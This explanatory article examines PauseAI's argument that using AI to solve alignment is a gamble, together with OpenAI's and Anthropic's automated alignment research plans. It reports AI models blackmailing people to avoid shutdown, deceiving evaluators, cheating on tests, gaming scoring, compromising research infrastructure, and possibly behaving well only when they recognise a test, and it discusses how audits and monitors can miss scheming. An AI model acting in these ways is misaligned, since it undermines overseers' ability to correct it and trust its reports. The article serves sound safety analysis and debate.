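# PauseAI's argument that relying on AI to solve alignment is a gamble

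## PauseAI, its demands and its protests

PauseAI is a protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to stop companies from training the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until people know how to build them safely. It started in the Netherlands in 2023 and has spread to more than a dozen countries. It objects both to how fast the leading AI companies are moving and to how they plan to make AI safe. The companies intend to hand much of the safety work to AI systems themselves, which PauseAI regards as gambling everyone's future on an untested method.

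*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work, which is the hard part. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing it line by line. A system may score well because it does what people want or because it has learned what people will approve of. An expert who can check the output has some chance of telling which, but that chance disappears when the work is too difficult for any expert to check.

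A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at practically every task. *Automated alignment research* means using AI systems to research how to align AI, with humans doing a shrinking share of the work. OpenAI based its Superalignment project, which ran from 2023 to 2024, on this idea.

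### From an open letter to a movement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the laboratories did not pause. Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur who had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, according to PauseAI's *About Us*.

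Meindertsma took the word "pause" from the letter, which proposed a pause of at least six months, but used it for one with no fixed length. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI asks for a ban on more powerful general systems until developers know how to build "provably safe AI" and the public has such systems under democratic control. This pause may be very short or last forever, depending on how hard those conditions are to meet, and PauseAI has not set out a test that a developer could pass.

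PauseAI says that GPT-4 is not going to kill us and that most of the next models probably won't either, but it fears what later models will do. It cites a mean estimate of around 14% among AI researchers for very bad outcomes such as human extinction, and asks who would board a plane with those odds of crashing. The median estimate was 5%, because a very worried minority raises the mean, though few people would board at 5% either. PauseAI says many of its members are techno-optimists who work in AI development or used to be excited about it.

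Maxime Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, is chief executive of PauseAI Global, the international organisation. Meindertsma chairs its three-person board. PauseAI also lists leaders for chapters in countries including Nigeria, Kenya, Serbia and Australia, but it is a small operation. In mid-2026, its leaders said they had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and they were appealing for money to keep going beyond October.

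### What the treaty would do

PauseAI keeps a policy proposal that it revises from time to time. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called on individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately, but did not expect any of them to hold back for long while others went ahead. It therefore proposed a treaty that every member state of the United Nations would sign. The treaty would create an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

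A developer would need the agency's approval twice, once before starting a large training run and again before releasing the result. As an example of "large" PauseAI gives one billion parameters, parameters being the internal numbers that training adjusts. That is a low bar, and plenty of modest models clear it. A second and much higher bar marks the systems that PauseAI actually wants to stop, and above it a developer could train only if the safety of the system "can be guaranteed". A model crosses that bar if any one of these holds:

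- it has more than 10¹² parameters (a trillion);
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, meaning single arithmetic operations;
- its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

An AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so finishing in about a month would take ten thousand such chips. A training run of that size is hard to hide, and PauseAI's case for verification depends on this. A few firms dominate the supply chain for AI chips, so inspectors could in principle track where the chips go. PauseAI would add inspections of data centres and chip factories, monitoring of energy use and financial flows, and rewards for whistleblowers.

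The third threshold is different because someone must judge before training what a model will be able to do, whereas an inspector can read a parameter count off a plan. But size is only a loose guide to ability, since better algorithms get more out of the same computation, which is presumably why PauseAI included a capability test.

PauseAI acknowledges that cheaper training is also the weak point of the whole scheme. It expects that somebody will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. Tracking large clusters of chips would then achieve little. So PauseAI suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms, and even limits on progress in computer hardware, including chip design and quantum computing. These demands go much further than a halt at a handful of companies, and they follow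 from leaving the length of the pause open. A six-month pause can rely on the fact that only giant data centres can train such models, but that probably won't stay true for thirty years.

Under the proposal, the pause could be permanent. PauseAI writes that alignment may turn out to be unsolvable, and that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". Solving alignment would not be enough to end the pause, because PauseAI holds that no single company or country should control a superintelligence, even a safe one. Before a system could be released, the agency would also have to find no dangerous capabilities in it, with the help of independent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), though PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone. These restrictions would not apply to narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

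### How the wording changed

Four months later, in the version of 4 February 2025, the demand had become a "temporary pause". PauseAI (2025) kept the clause about never allowing training, so "temporary" expresses a hope about alignment research and sets no limit on the treaty. PauseAI also replaced the reference to GPT-4 with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across dozens of academic and professional subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, so the threshold hardly changed.

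In the larger revision, PauseAI asked for a new way of making treaties, after three international AI summits had produced nothing legally binding. The process would have to be fast, secure the involvement of both the United States and China, and give no single country a veto. These requirements seem hard to reconcile, because if a treaty cannot work without both countries, each has a veto in practice, whatever the procedure.

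By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had named the proposed agency the AI Safety Agency and explained how "democratic control" would work. A sufficiently large coalition of countries could block the release of a superhuman system even if it was safe, and could object to the instructions its operators gave it or the values its developers trained into it.

The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so a treaty with the thresholds of 2024 or 2025 would forbid companies to train even a replacement for systems that people already use every day, unless they could guarantee its safety. That is stricter than freezing companies at their current level. PauseAI says that almost all existing AI would remain legal. This is clearly right for narrow systems, but a new version of a leading commercial chatbot would not be legal under either set of thresholds without that guarantee.

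### PauseAI US

Holly Elmore, the best-known American advocate of a pause, founded and runs PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI. She trained as an evolutionary biologist and had worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, she explains that after the open letter she saw an approach "that wasn't being tried". By the time of The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she was leading the movement in the US and had organised two protests within a few months. One was against Meta's practice of letting anyone download its language models, and the other came ahead of Britain's AI summit.

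The relationship between PauseAI and PauseAI US is not obvious from outside. PauseAI lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters and says that PauseAI US runs its own campaigns as a national organisation while the international body coordinates. Fournes and his colleagues have also called PauseAI US a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach, and people they asked for money in 2026 pressed them to explain the history. Journalists do not always distinguish between the two. For example, the presenter of PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson* introduced Elmore as executive director of PauseAI.

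Their central demand is the same. Elmore's group wants an international treaty that pauses frontier development until there is representative oversight and work can continue safely, and it pursues this by organising local groups, educating the public and lobbying officials. Some of its lobbying has much more modest aims. In May 2025 PauseAI US (2025) asked its followers to contact their senators about a bill that would have overridden state AI laws. It wanted them to request a point of order under the Byrd Rule, which lets senators strike matter unrelated to the budget from certain budget bills. Success would not have paused AI development but would have left the states free to regulate, which was probably a more useful request for a group with few allies in Congress.

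### The protests

PauseAI commits itself to peaceful protest. It argues that demonstrations can shift public opinion and policy, and makes the sweeping claim that there is no evidence of a backlash unless a protest turns violent. Its leaders also think politicians have already heard the argument but don't see enough voters who care about it. They say a member of the European Parliament agreed with them at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

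PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, brought a handful of people to Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. That November it protested outside the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. In February 2024 its members gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, partly because the company had dropped a rule against military uses of its models. On 13 May 2024, shortly before the next summit in Seoul, PauseAI held coordinated protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and the United States. PauseAI reports a larger round of protests for the French summit in February 2025, which added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In June 2025 it held what was then its biggest protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. By mid-2026 its largest protest, also in London, had drawn 300 people, and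 the organisers believed it was the largest AI safety protest held anywhere.

Later crowds were larger, and PauseAI was no longer the obvious organiser. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) shows hundreds of people marching in San Francisco on 11 July 2026, from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some held a giant "PAUSE AI" banner below OpenAI's headquarters, while marchers on the road carried one reading "STOP THE AI RACE", which is also the name of a separate campaign. The banners are evidence that sympathisers came, but not of who called the march.

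Other groups also protested that year, with different tactics or different grievances. In August, thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were removed, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. On 20 October, the nonprofit Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions had launched in August, held walkouts in 50 American cities and campuses under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". About two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026), and one of their signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". They wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules, which is close to PauseAI's demand for democratic control but does not depend on any view about alignment.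 The eighteen partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include Stop the AI Race, the Women's March and a nurses' union, but not PauseAI.

The clearest case of a PauseAI protest that autumn was a march through Paris, called for 14 November by the French branch, Pause IA, to demand an international treaty. Boero (2026) announced it eight days ahead in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*. The planned route ran from the American embassy to the Chinese one because the movement believes neither country will stop alone and so addresses its demand to both.

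Five days after the date of the march, Anthropic went public, and protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. AFP's *'We don’t want to die': protesters slam Claude creator Anthropic after IPO* (2026) put the crowd at around a hundred, while Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, put it at more than a hundred. Police arrested four people for blocking the doors, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, which uses the kind of civil disobedience PauseAI avoids. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) also reported a parallel protest in New York. By 2 December, Elliot Callender, 22, had reached the tenth day of a hunger strike at the same building. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, contrasted his strike with the reluctance of most AI safety advocates to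 take drastic measures.

Pho reports that the crowd at Anthropic wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, a narrower demand than PauseAI's treaty. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design, train or refine AI systems and so speed up their own development. Automated alignment research is closely related. A company that builds an AI system able to research how to make its successors safe will very likely have a system that can also research how to make them more capable.

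## The argument, premise by premise

PauseAI's argument is a reply to a plan that OpenAI published on 5 July 2023, two months after the movement began. The leading companies have since revised the plan, but they still expect AI to do most of the work of aligning AI.

### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way of controlling a superintelligence. Developers aligned their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only while people can check the answers, and OpenAI did not expect that to last.

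OpenAI planned to get around this by building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", running it on vast amounts of computing power and using it to align more capable systems step by step. The company gave itself four years and promised the project's team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that computing power.

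The automated researcher would itself have to be trustworthy. OpenAI proposed to get there in three steps:

1. Train it on work that people find hard to judge. Other AI systems would help people evaluate the work (researchers call this *scalable oversight*), and OpenAI would study how a model applies what it learned under supervision to tasks that nobody can supervise.
2. Validate the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
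3. Stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the methods detect them.

Nobody should trust the methods if they miss a fault that researchers planted for the stress test, but they could find every planted fault and still miss one that arose naturally.

Jan Leike, who led the project with Ilya Sutskever, explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). AI would take over one kind of research task after another until it did 99% or 99.9% of the work, and human researchers would get through a hundred or a thousand times as much. Leike expected the first automated researcher to work out "how to better align the next iteration of itself", rather than solve the problem of superintelligence. The next version would then do the same with more brainpower. Each generation would only need to align a slightly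 more capable one, so nobody would have to get from human-level AI to superintelligence in one leap.

Filan asked what would be left to solve once developers could safely build an AI able to do this research. It would have to be creative, good at planning and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong, so building it safely might already be most of the problem. Leike replied that nobody knows what order these skills will appear in. Developers could measure how well a model lies, or copies itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps with research.

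### The plan in 2026

Leike now works at Anthropic and still holds to the plan. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he writes that the job is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as Anthropic's own researchers and that they "trust more than ourselves" to do it well, rather than to align superintelligence directly. He thinks this is in sight, partly because experts will be able to read and understand what a human-level researcher does. In 2023 he pictured the equivalent of millions of such researchers and said that nobody could look at all their work. Both statements can be true, since an expert may be able to understand any one paper without having time to read them all.

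In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes that such a system could help solve alignment. It reports that it already has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It also admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and cannot assume that safety work will keep pace.

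Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to find a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". This is close to the problem PauseAI sees, because the help would have to come from systems that people don't yet know how to align.

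Anthropic's timetable may be shorter. In its safety roadmap of October 2026, the company considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or at least dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams, including those in AI. In *When AI builds itself*, from June, it lists how alignment gets solved under full recursive self-improvement among the things it is least certain about. Models might find solutions that people have missed, or the rare faults of today's models might compound as each generation builds the next, until people lose control.

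### PauseAI's replies

PauseAI has answered all this in short, scattered texts. Its FAQ describes OpenAI's strategy as "we need to get to superintelligence first" and objects that OpenAI does not believe it has solved alignment. "First" seems to mean ahead of rivals. This description of Superalignment is incomplete because it omits OpenAI's plan to use a weaker AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. The word "gamble" also comes from the FAQ, where PauseAI applies it to the companies' whole enterprise.

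In a flyer that addresses the point more directly, PauseAI says that OpenAI's official plan to prevent human extinction is to have future AI systems solve the alignment problem, and concludes that "No one has a serious plan". The footnote cites an earlier OpenAI post on alignment research, so PauseAI was objecting to the general idea, not only to the Superalignment team.

In a long 2024 interview for Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it*, Meindertsma talked at length about racing, irreversible mistakes and who gets to decide, but never mentioned the automated researcher. Elmore put the basic case more bluntly on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that year, saying that "we don't know what we're doing" and that people need to know that each step of development is safe.

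Others have been more direct. In July 2023 the entrepreneur Liron Shapira responded to the Superalignment announcement with an opinion piece in The Information, "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead". The fullest version of the argument is an individual's essay, *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, which argues that the companies have admitted defeat on a problem of unknown difficulty and now rely on a technique that nobody has ever used.

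The complete argument is therefore a reconstruction, and PauseAI's own words support some parts better than others:

1. *Nobody has solved alignment, and the companies admit it.* PauseAI says this in both the FAQ and the flyer.
2. *The companies' plan requires powerful AI before anyone has a solution.* This is partly an inference. PauseAI describes the plan as relying on future AI but does not spell out the problem of order.
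3. *Race pressure cuts the time for checking.* PauseAI says that companies sacrifice safety in a "race to the bottom". Applying this to the checking of automated research is an inference.
4. *Nobody can undo a failure, but people can end a pause.* Meindertsma says almost exactly this.
5. *So nobody may take the bet on everyone's behalf.* Meindertsma objects to a small group deciding humanity's fate. The general rule is an inference.

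The companies accept, with a qualification, that alignment is unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for an internal audience at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". The problem that remains unsolved is how to align a system whose work people can no longer check.

### An illustration of the odds

PauseAI has not estimated how likely automated alignment is to fail. A hypothetical example, not PauseAI's, shows how small risks compound over generations of AI. Suppose it takes 20 generations to reach superintelligence and each one aligns its successor with 99% reliability. If the failures are independent and nobody catches any of them, the chance that every alignment succeeds is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

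That figure is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that all 20 links hold |
|---|---|
| 1% failure rate, nobody catches a failure | 82% |
| 1% failure rate, checks catch half of failures | 90% |
| 1% failure rate, checks catch nine in ten | 98% |
| Failure rate starts at 1% and doubles every five generations, no checks | 46% |
| Failure rate starts at 1% and halves every five generations, no checks | 91% |

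Much of the disagreement is about whether the failure rate rises or falls along the chain. Leike expects each generation to bring more intelligence to the problem. In *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects flaws to pass from each generation to the next and compares the process to "a large game of telephone". Both views are guesses, because nobody has observed such a chain.

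Correlated errors make the chain more likely to hold, but they make checking less reliable. Suppose a single hidden flaw in the method decides every case, so that either all 20 links hold or all fail. The chain then holds 99% of the time, compared with 82% if the links fail independently. Three reviewers who each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but three copies of the same model, with the same blind spots, would still miss one in ten. A reader commenting on Leike's post made a similar objection, that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by a few closely related models would lose that protection.

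OpenAI's plan includes validation and stress tests to catch failures, so the 82% figure is too pessimistic if they work. But even a 98% chance of success would be alarming if the other 2% meant human extinction.

### Whether a failure or a pause can be undone

Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Meindertsma for Clearer Thinking, suggested that a pause with no clear end would leave developers in a "weird limbo". Meindertsma conceded that he didn't know when development should resume, but replied that people can end a pause whenever they decide to, whereas reaching superhuman intelligence would be "very, very irreversible".

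People might get no second attempt at alignment, because a superintelligence that resisted shutdown would outdo them at anything they tried against it. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, where people can always recover from a failure and try again.

Most failures along the way would be less final. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a training service and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It could do this because people were still in charge. PauseAI fears a level of capability beyond which people could no longer intervene, and nobody knows where that level is. Developers who approached it in small steps might get some warning, but Meindertsma thinks the high cost of training runs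 gives companies a reason to make each new model a large jump.

The other half of the premise, that people can end a pause, is weaker than it sounds. Under PauseAI's proposal, ending the pause requires a safety guarantee that nobody has defined. Politicians who lifted the pause too early might be blamed for a catastrophe, while few people would blame them for cures that went undiscovered because of it. So there is some reason to expect a pause to outlast its usefulness. Anthropic argues that a pause is credible only if the conditions for lifting it are set in advance, and PauseAI has not set them.

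Ending a pause also cannot bring back the people who died while it lasted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive recalls losing his father to an illness that became curable within a few years. He still argues for slowing down, which suggests that the harm caused by delay need not be decisive.

Some rough numbers, again illustrative, show how long a pause could last before it led to more deaths than it prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. If the chance of a very bad outcome is 5%, the median estimate, and that outcome would kill all eight billion people, a pause that removed the risk entirely would save 400 million lives on average, as many as would be lost in 67 years of delay. If the pause lowered the risk by only one percentage point,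 the break-even point would fall to about 13 years. Counting future generations would favour caution much more strongly. On these numbers, a pause of a few years is easy to defend, but the case for an indefinite one depends heavily on how much it would reduce the risk.

### Who may take the bet

The aeroplane analogy in PauseAI's FAQ is about consent as well as danger. PauseAI writes that "we're all boarding the AI plane". A passenger who dislikes the odds can refuse a test flight, but nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence.

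The 14% figure behind the comparison, however, is much weaker evidence than an aircraft engineer's estimate would be. Aircraft engineers can draw on test data and crash records, while AI researchers are giving opinions about a machine that nobody has built. PauseAI reports that safety researchers' estimates run from 2% to 97%, which suggests that their methods are unreliable. It also concedes that selection may bias these surveys, since people who fear AI tend to go into safety and people who expect it to be beneficial tend to go into AI. The 14% is an estimate of very bad outcomes in general, not of how often automated alignment would fail. But this uncertainty doesn't justify going ahead, since a regulator would ground a plane if the airline could not say whether the risk was 2% or 97%.

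In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the comparison with rolling "grim cosmic dice", arguing that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The odds surely depend on what people do, but that need not count against a pause. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given serious investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. PauseAI also wants that coordination, and a 7% existential risk is still frightening.

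OpenAI and PauseAI sound surprisingly alike on consent. OpenAI writes that whether and how to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement must depend on "informed democratic choices". PauseAI can fairly reply that the company has set a date for its automated researcher before anyone has made such a choice. Critics outside the movement share this complaint. Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

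But a pause is also a decision made for everyone, including patients who would gladly accept some risk for a cure. Unanimous consent is impossible either way, so the principle supports a public decision, and the public could decide to go ahead. Meindertsma expects it wouldn't, and he recalled surveys in which about 70% of people wanted to slow AI down. Greenberg suggested that voters are focused on other issues, so politicians may not see those answers as a mandate. PauseAI's demand for democratic control follows fairly directly from the consent premise, but its demand for a safety guarantee also needs the premise about irreversible failure.

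### PauseAI and technical safety work

Calling the plan a gamble means that it could fail disastrously and that nobody knows the odds. The argument does not require automated alignment to be impossible, although PauseAI sometimes sounds as if it believes something stronger, as when its flyer says that no one has a serious plan. Elmore also leaves the question open, saying only that people may discover that superintelligence will never be safe.

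The argument is also compatible with using AI for safety research. Leike reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, already writes almost all of the research code for such work, and researchers could keep using existing models during a pause. But PauseAI has reason to oppose building more powerful models to do the research. If Pachocki is right that some of the theory will probably have to wait for more powerful AI, researchers with existing models could get stuck, and a pause meant to last until they succeed might become permanent.

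Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that people should "definitely contribute to AI safety" and that his main reason for a pause is to give safety researchers more time. PauseAI US is more guarded. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of its conference in Washington, lists among the talking points "We cautiously support some technical safety work" and a refusal to work with the AI companies, on the grounds that industry can too easily capture such work. Elmore is harsher about people who take jobs at those companies. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic, she called him a "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, she rejected the whole strategy of changing the companies from inside.

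One commenter on the conference report said that even cautiously supporting only some safety work was "insane", because powerful AI is probably coming and people urgently need to know how to align it. The attendee replied that much technical work is worth doing, including most research into models' internal workings, but not attempts to automate AI research. The attendee argued that those would mainly make AI more capable: "The faster you build it, the sooner you die." The attendee was speaking personally, not for PauseAI US.

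## Can AI be trusted to do alignment research?

PauseAI regards automated alignment research as untested. That was accurate in July 2023, when OpenAI announced Superalignment. By late 2026, Anthropic had published two experiments in which its models did alignment research with little human help and scored higher than human researchers. These results are evidence for the approach, though both experiments tested the kind of work that is easiest to check.

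### Leike's case for optimism

In early 2025 Jan Leike was getting nervous because companies were relying increasingly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results, and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set a record for deception. Leike wrote an internal memo about the problem, but he says in *Alignment is not solved* that the memo "didn't age well".

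He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits, in which one AI system puts the model under test into a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to draw it into bad behaviour. Another AI system then grades the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. Fairly simple measures were enough to produce these improvements. Most of the earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down, but the rate fell to roughly zero after Anthropic added some training data aimed at such behaviour.

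Leike also points out that Claude already does much of the research. By the end of 2025, it could run standard experiments mostly by itself and did most of the transcript reading. He expects it to take over the rest through small improvements, which would let researchers adapt their safeguards along the way. If models turn out to have poor *research taste* (the sense of which ideas are worth trying), they could make up for this by trying many ideas and repeating the experiments that look promising.

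He admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard *fuzzy tasks*, which are research tasks with no clear test of whether they were done well, and that the company doesn't really know why. He also says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce.

The audits are another weak point. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike thinks this has a minor effect, since Opus 4.5 became less suspicious of tests and behaved better after Anthropic removed some training data that had made it suspicious. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a version of an Anthropic model, saved during training, that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect this severe misalignment.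 Good audit scores are therefore weaker evidence than the trend in Leike's post suggests.

### The April experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic tested whether its models could make progress on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the open research problem of training a more capable model using only guidance from a less capable one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a superintelligence they have to supervise.

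Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The strong model had to learn this from the weak model's judgements, which were often wrong. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

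PGR = (strong model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct answers to learn from − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% by learning only from the weak teacher, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between them, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75.

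Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion and shared code and findings with the others. Nobody told them what steps to follow, because fixed workflows had made earlier versions perform worse.

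The comparison favors the agents because they were free to invent new methods, while the people were tuning known ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. The methods' results on other tasks are more informative, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that these were mixed. The best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task. On a coding task it scored 0.47, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

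The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, but its gain of half a point was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the winning method may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

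The researchers needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them, which supports Leike's claim that experts can keep up. But Anthropic had chosen a problem with a single objective score, and it says the result is "certainly not" a sign that its models are general-purpose alignment scientists. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train models for fuzzier work, but those methods would have to work on large models, and the one trial on a large model failed.

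### Ten known faults

The second experiment, from August, dealt with faults that people actually find in chatbots. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults for which public tests exist, and small open models that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or use a stronger model's answers as training data.

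Each fault had three to five tests. The researchers combined them with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not do well by fixing one test and ignoring the others. The first version of the paper had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and lists how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the best method closed:

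| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
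| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations with an AI auditor, the new models behaved better in almost every comparison. Methods that agents developed against only one test did not carry over this way.

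The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of the faults. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not see how their ideas performed and revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

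The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report that scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test could not detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

Another trial came closer to what the companies plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The trial resembles one step in the 20-generation example, and it went well. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet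 5 was trying to raise that model's score on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge the outcome.

Agents in both experiments also tried to game the scoring, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they caught.

### How honest research could mislead

The most careful case against the plan comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if the first automated researcher is not *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal, its work could still convince people that a dangerous successor is safe.

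The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming. Researchers cannot test this directly by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. That judgement is a fuzzy task, meaning that its criteria are hard to write down. People can do some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, but this one is particularly difficult because their judgements about what a body of research implies are often systematically wrong.

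Human supervision is a weak guide for an AI researcher. If people train it by approving or rejecting its work, training removes the errors they catch and leaves mostly the ones they tend to miss. The AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

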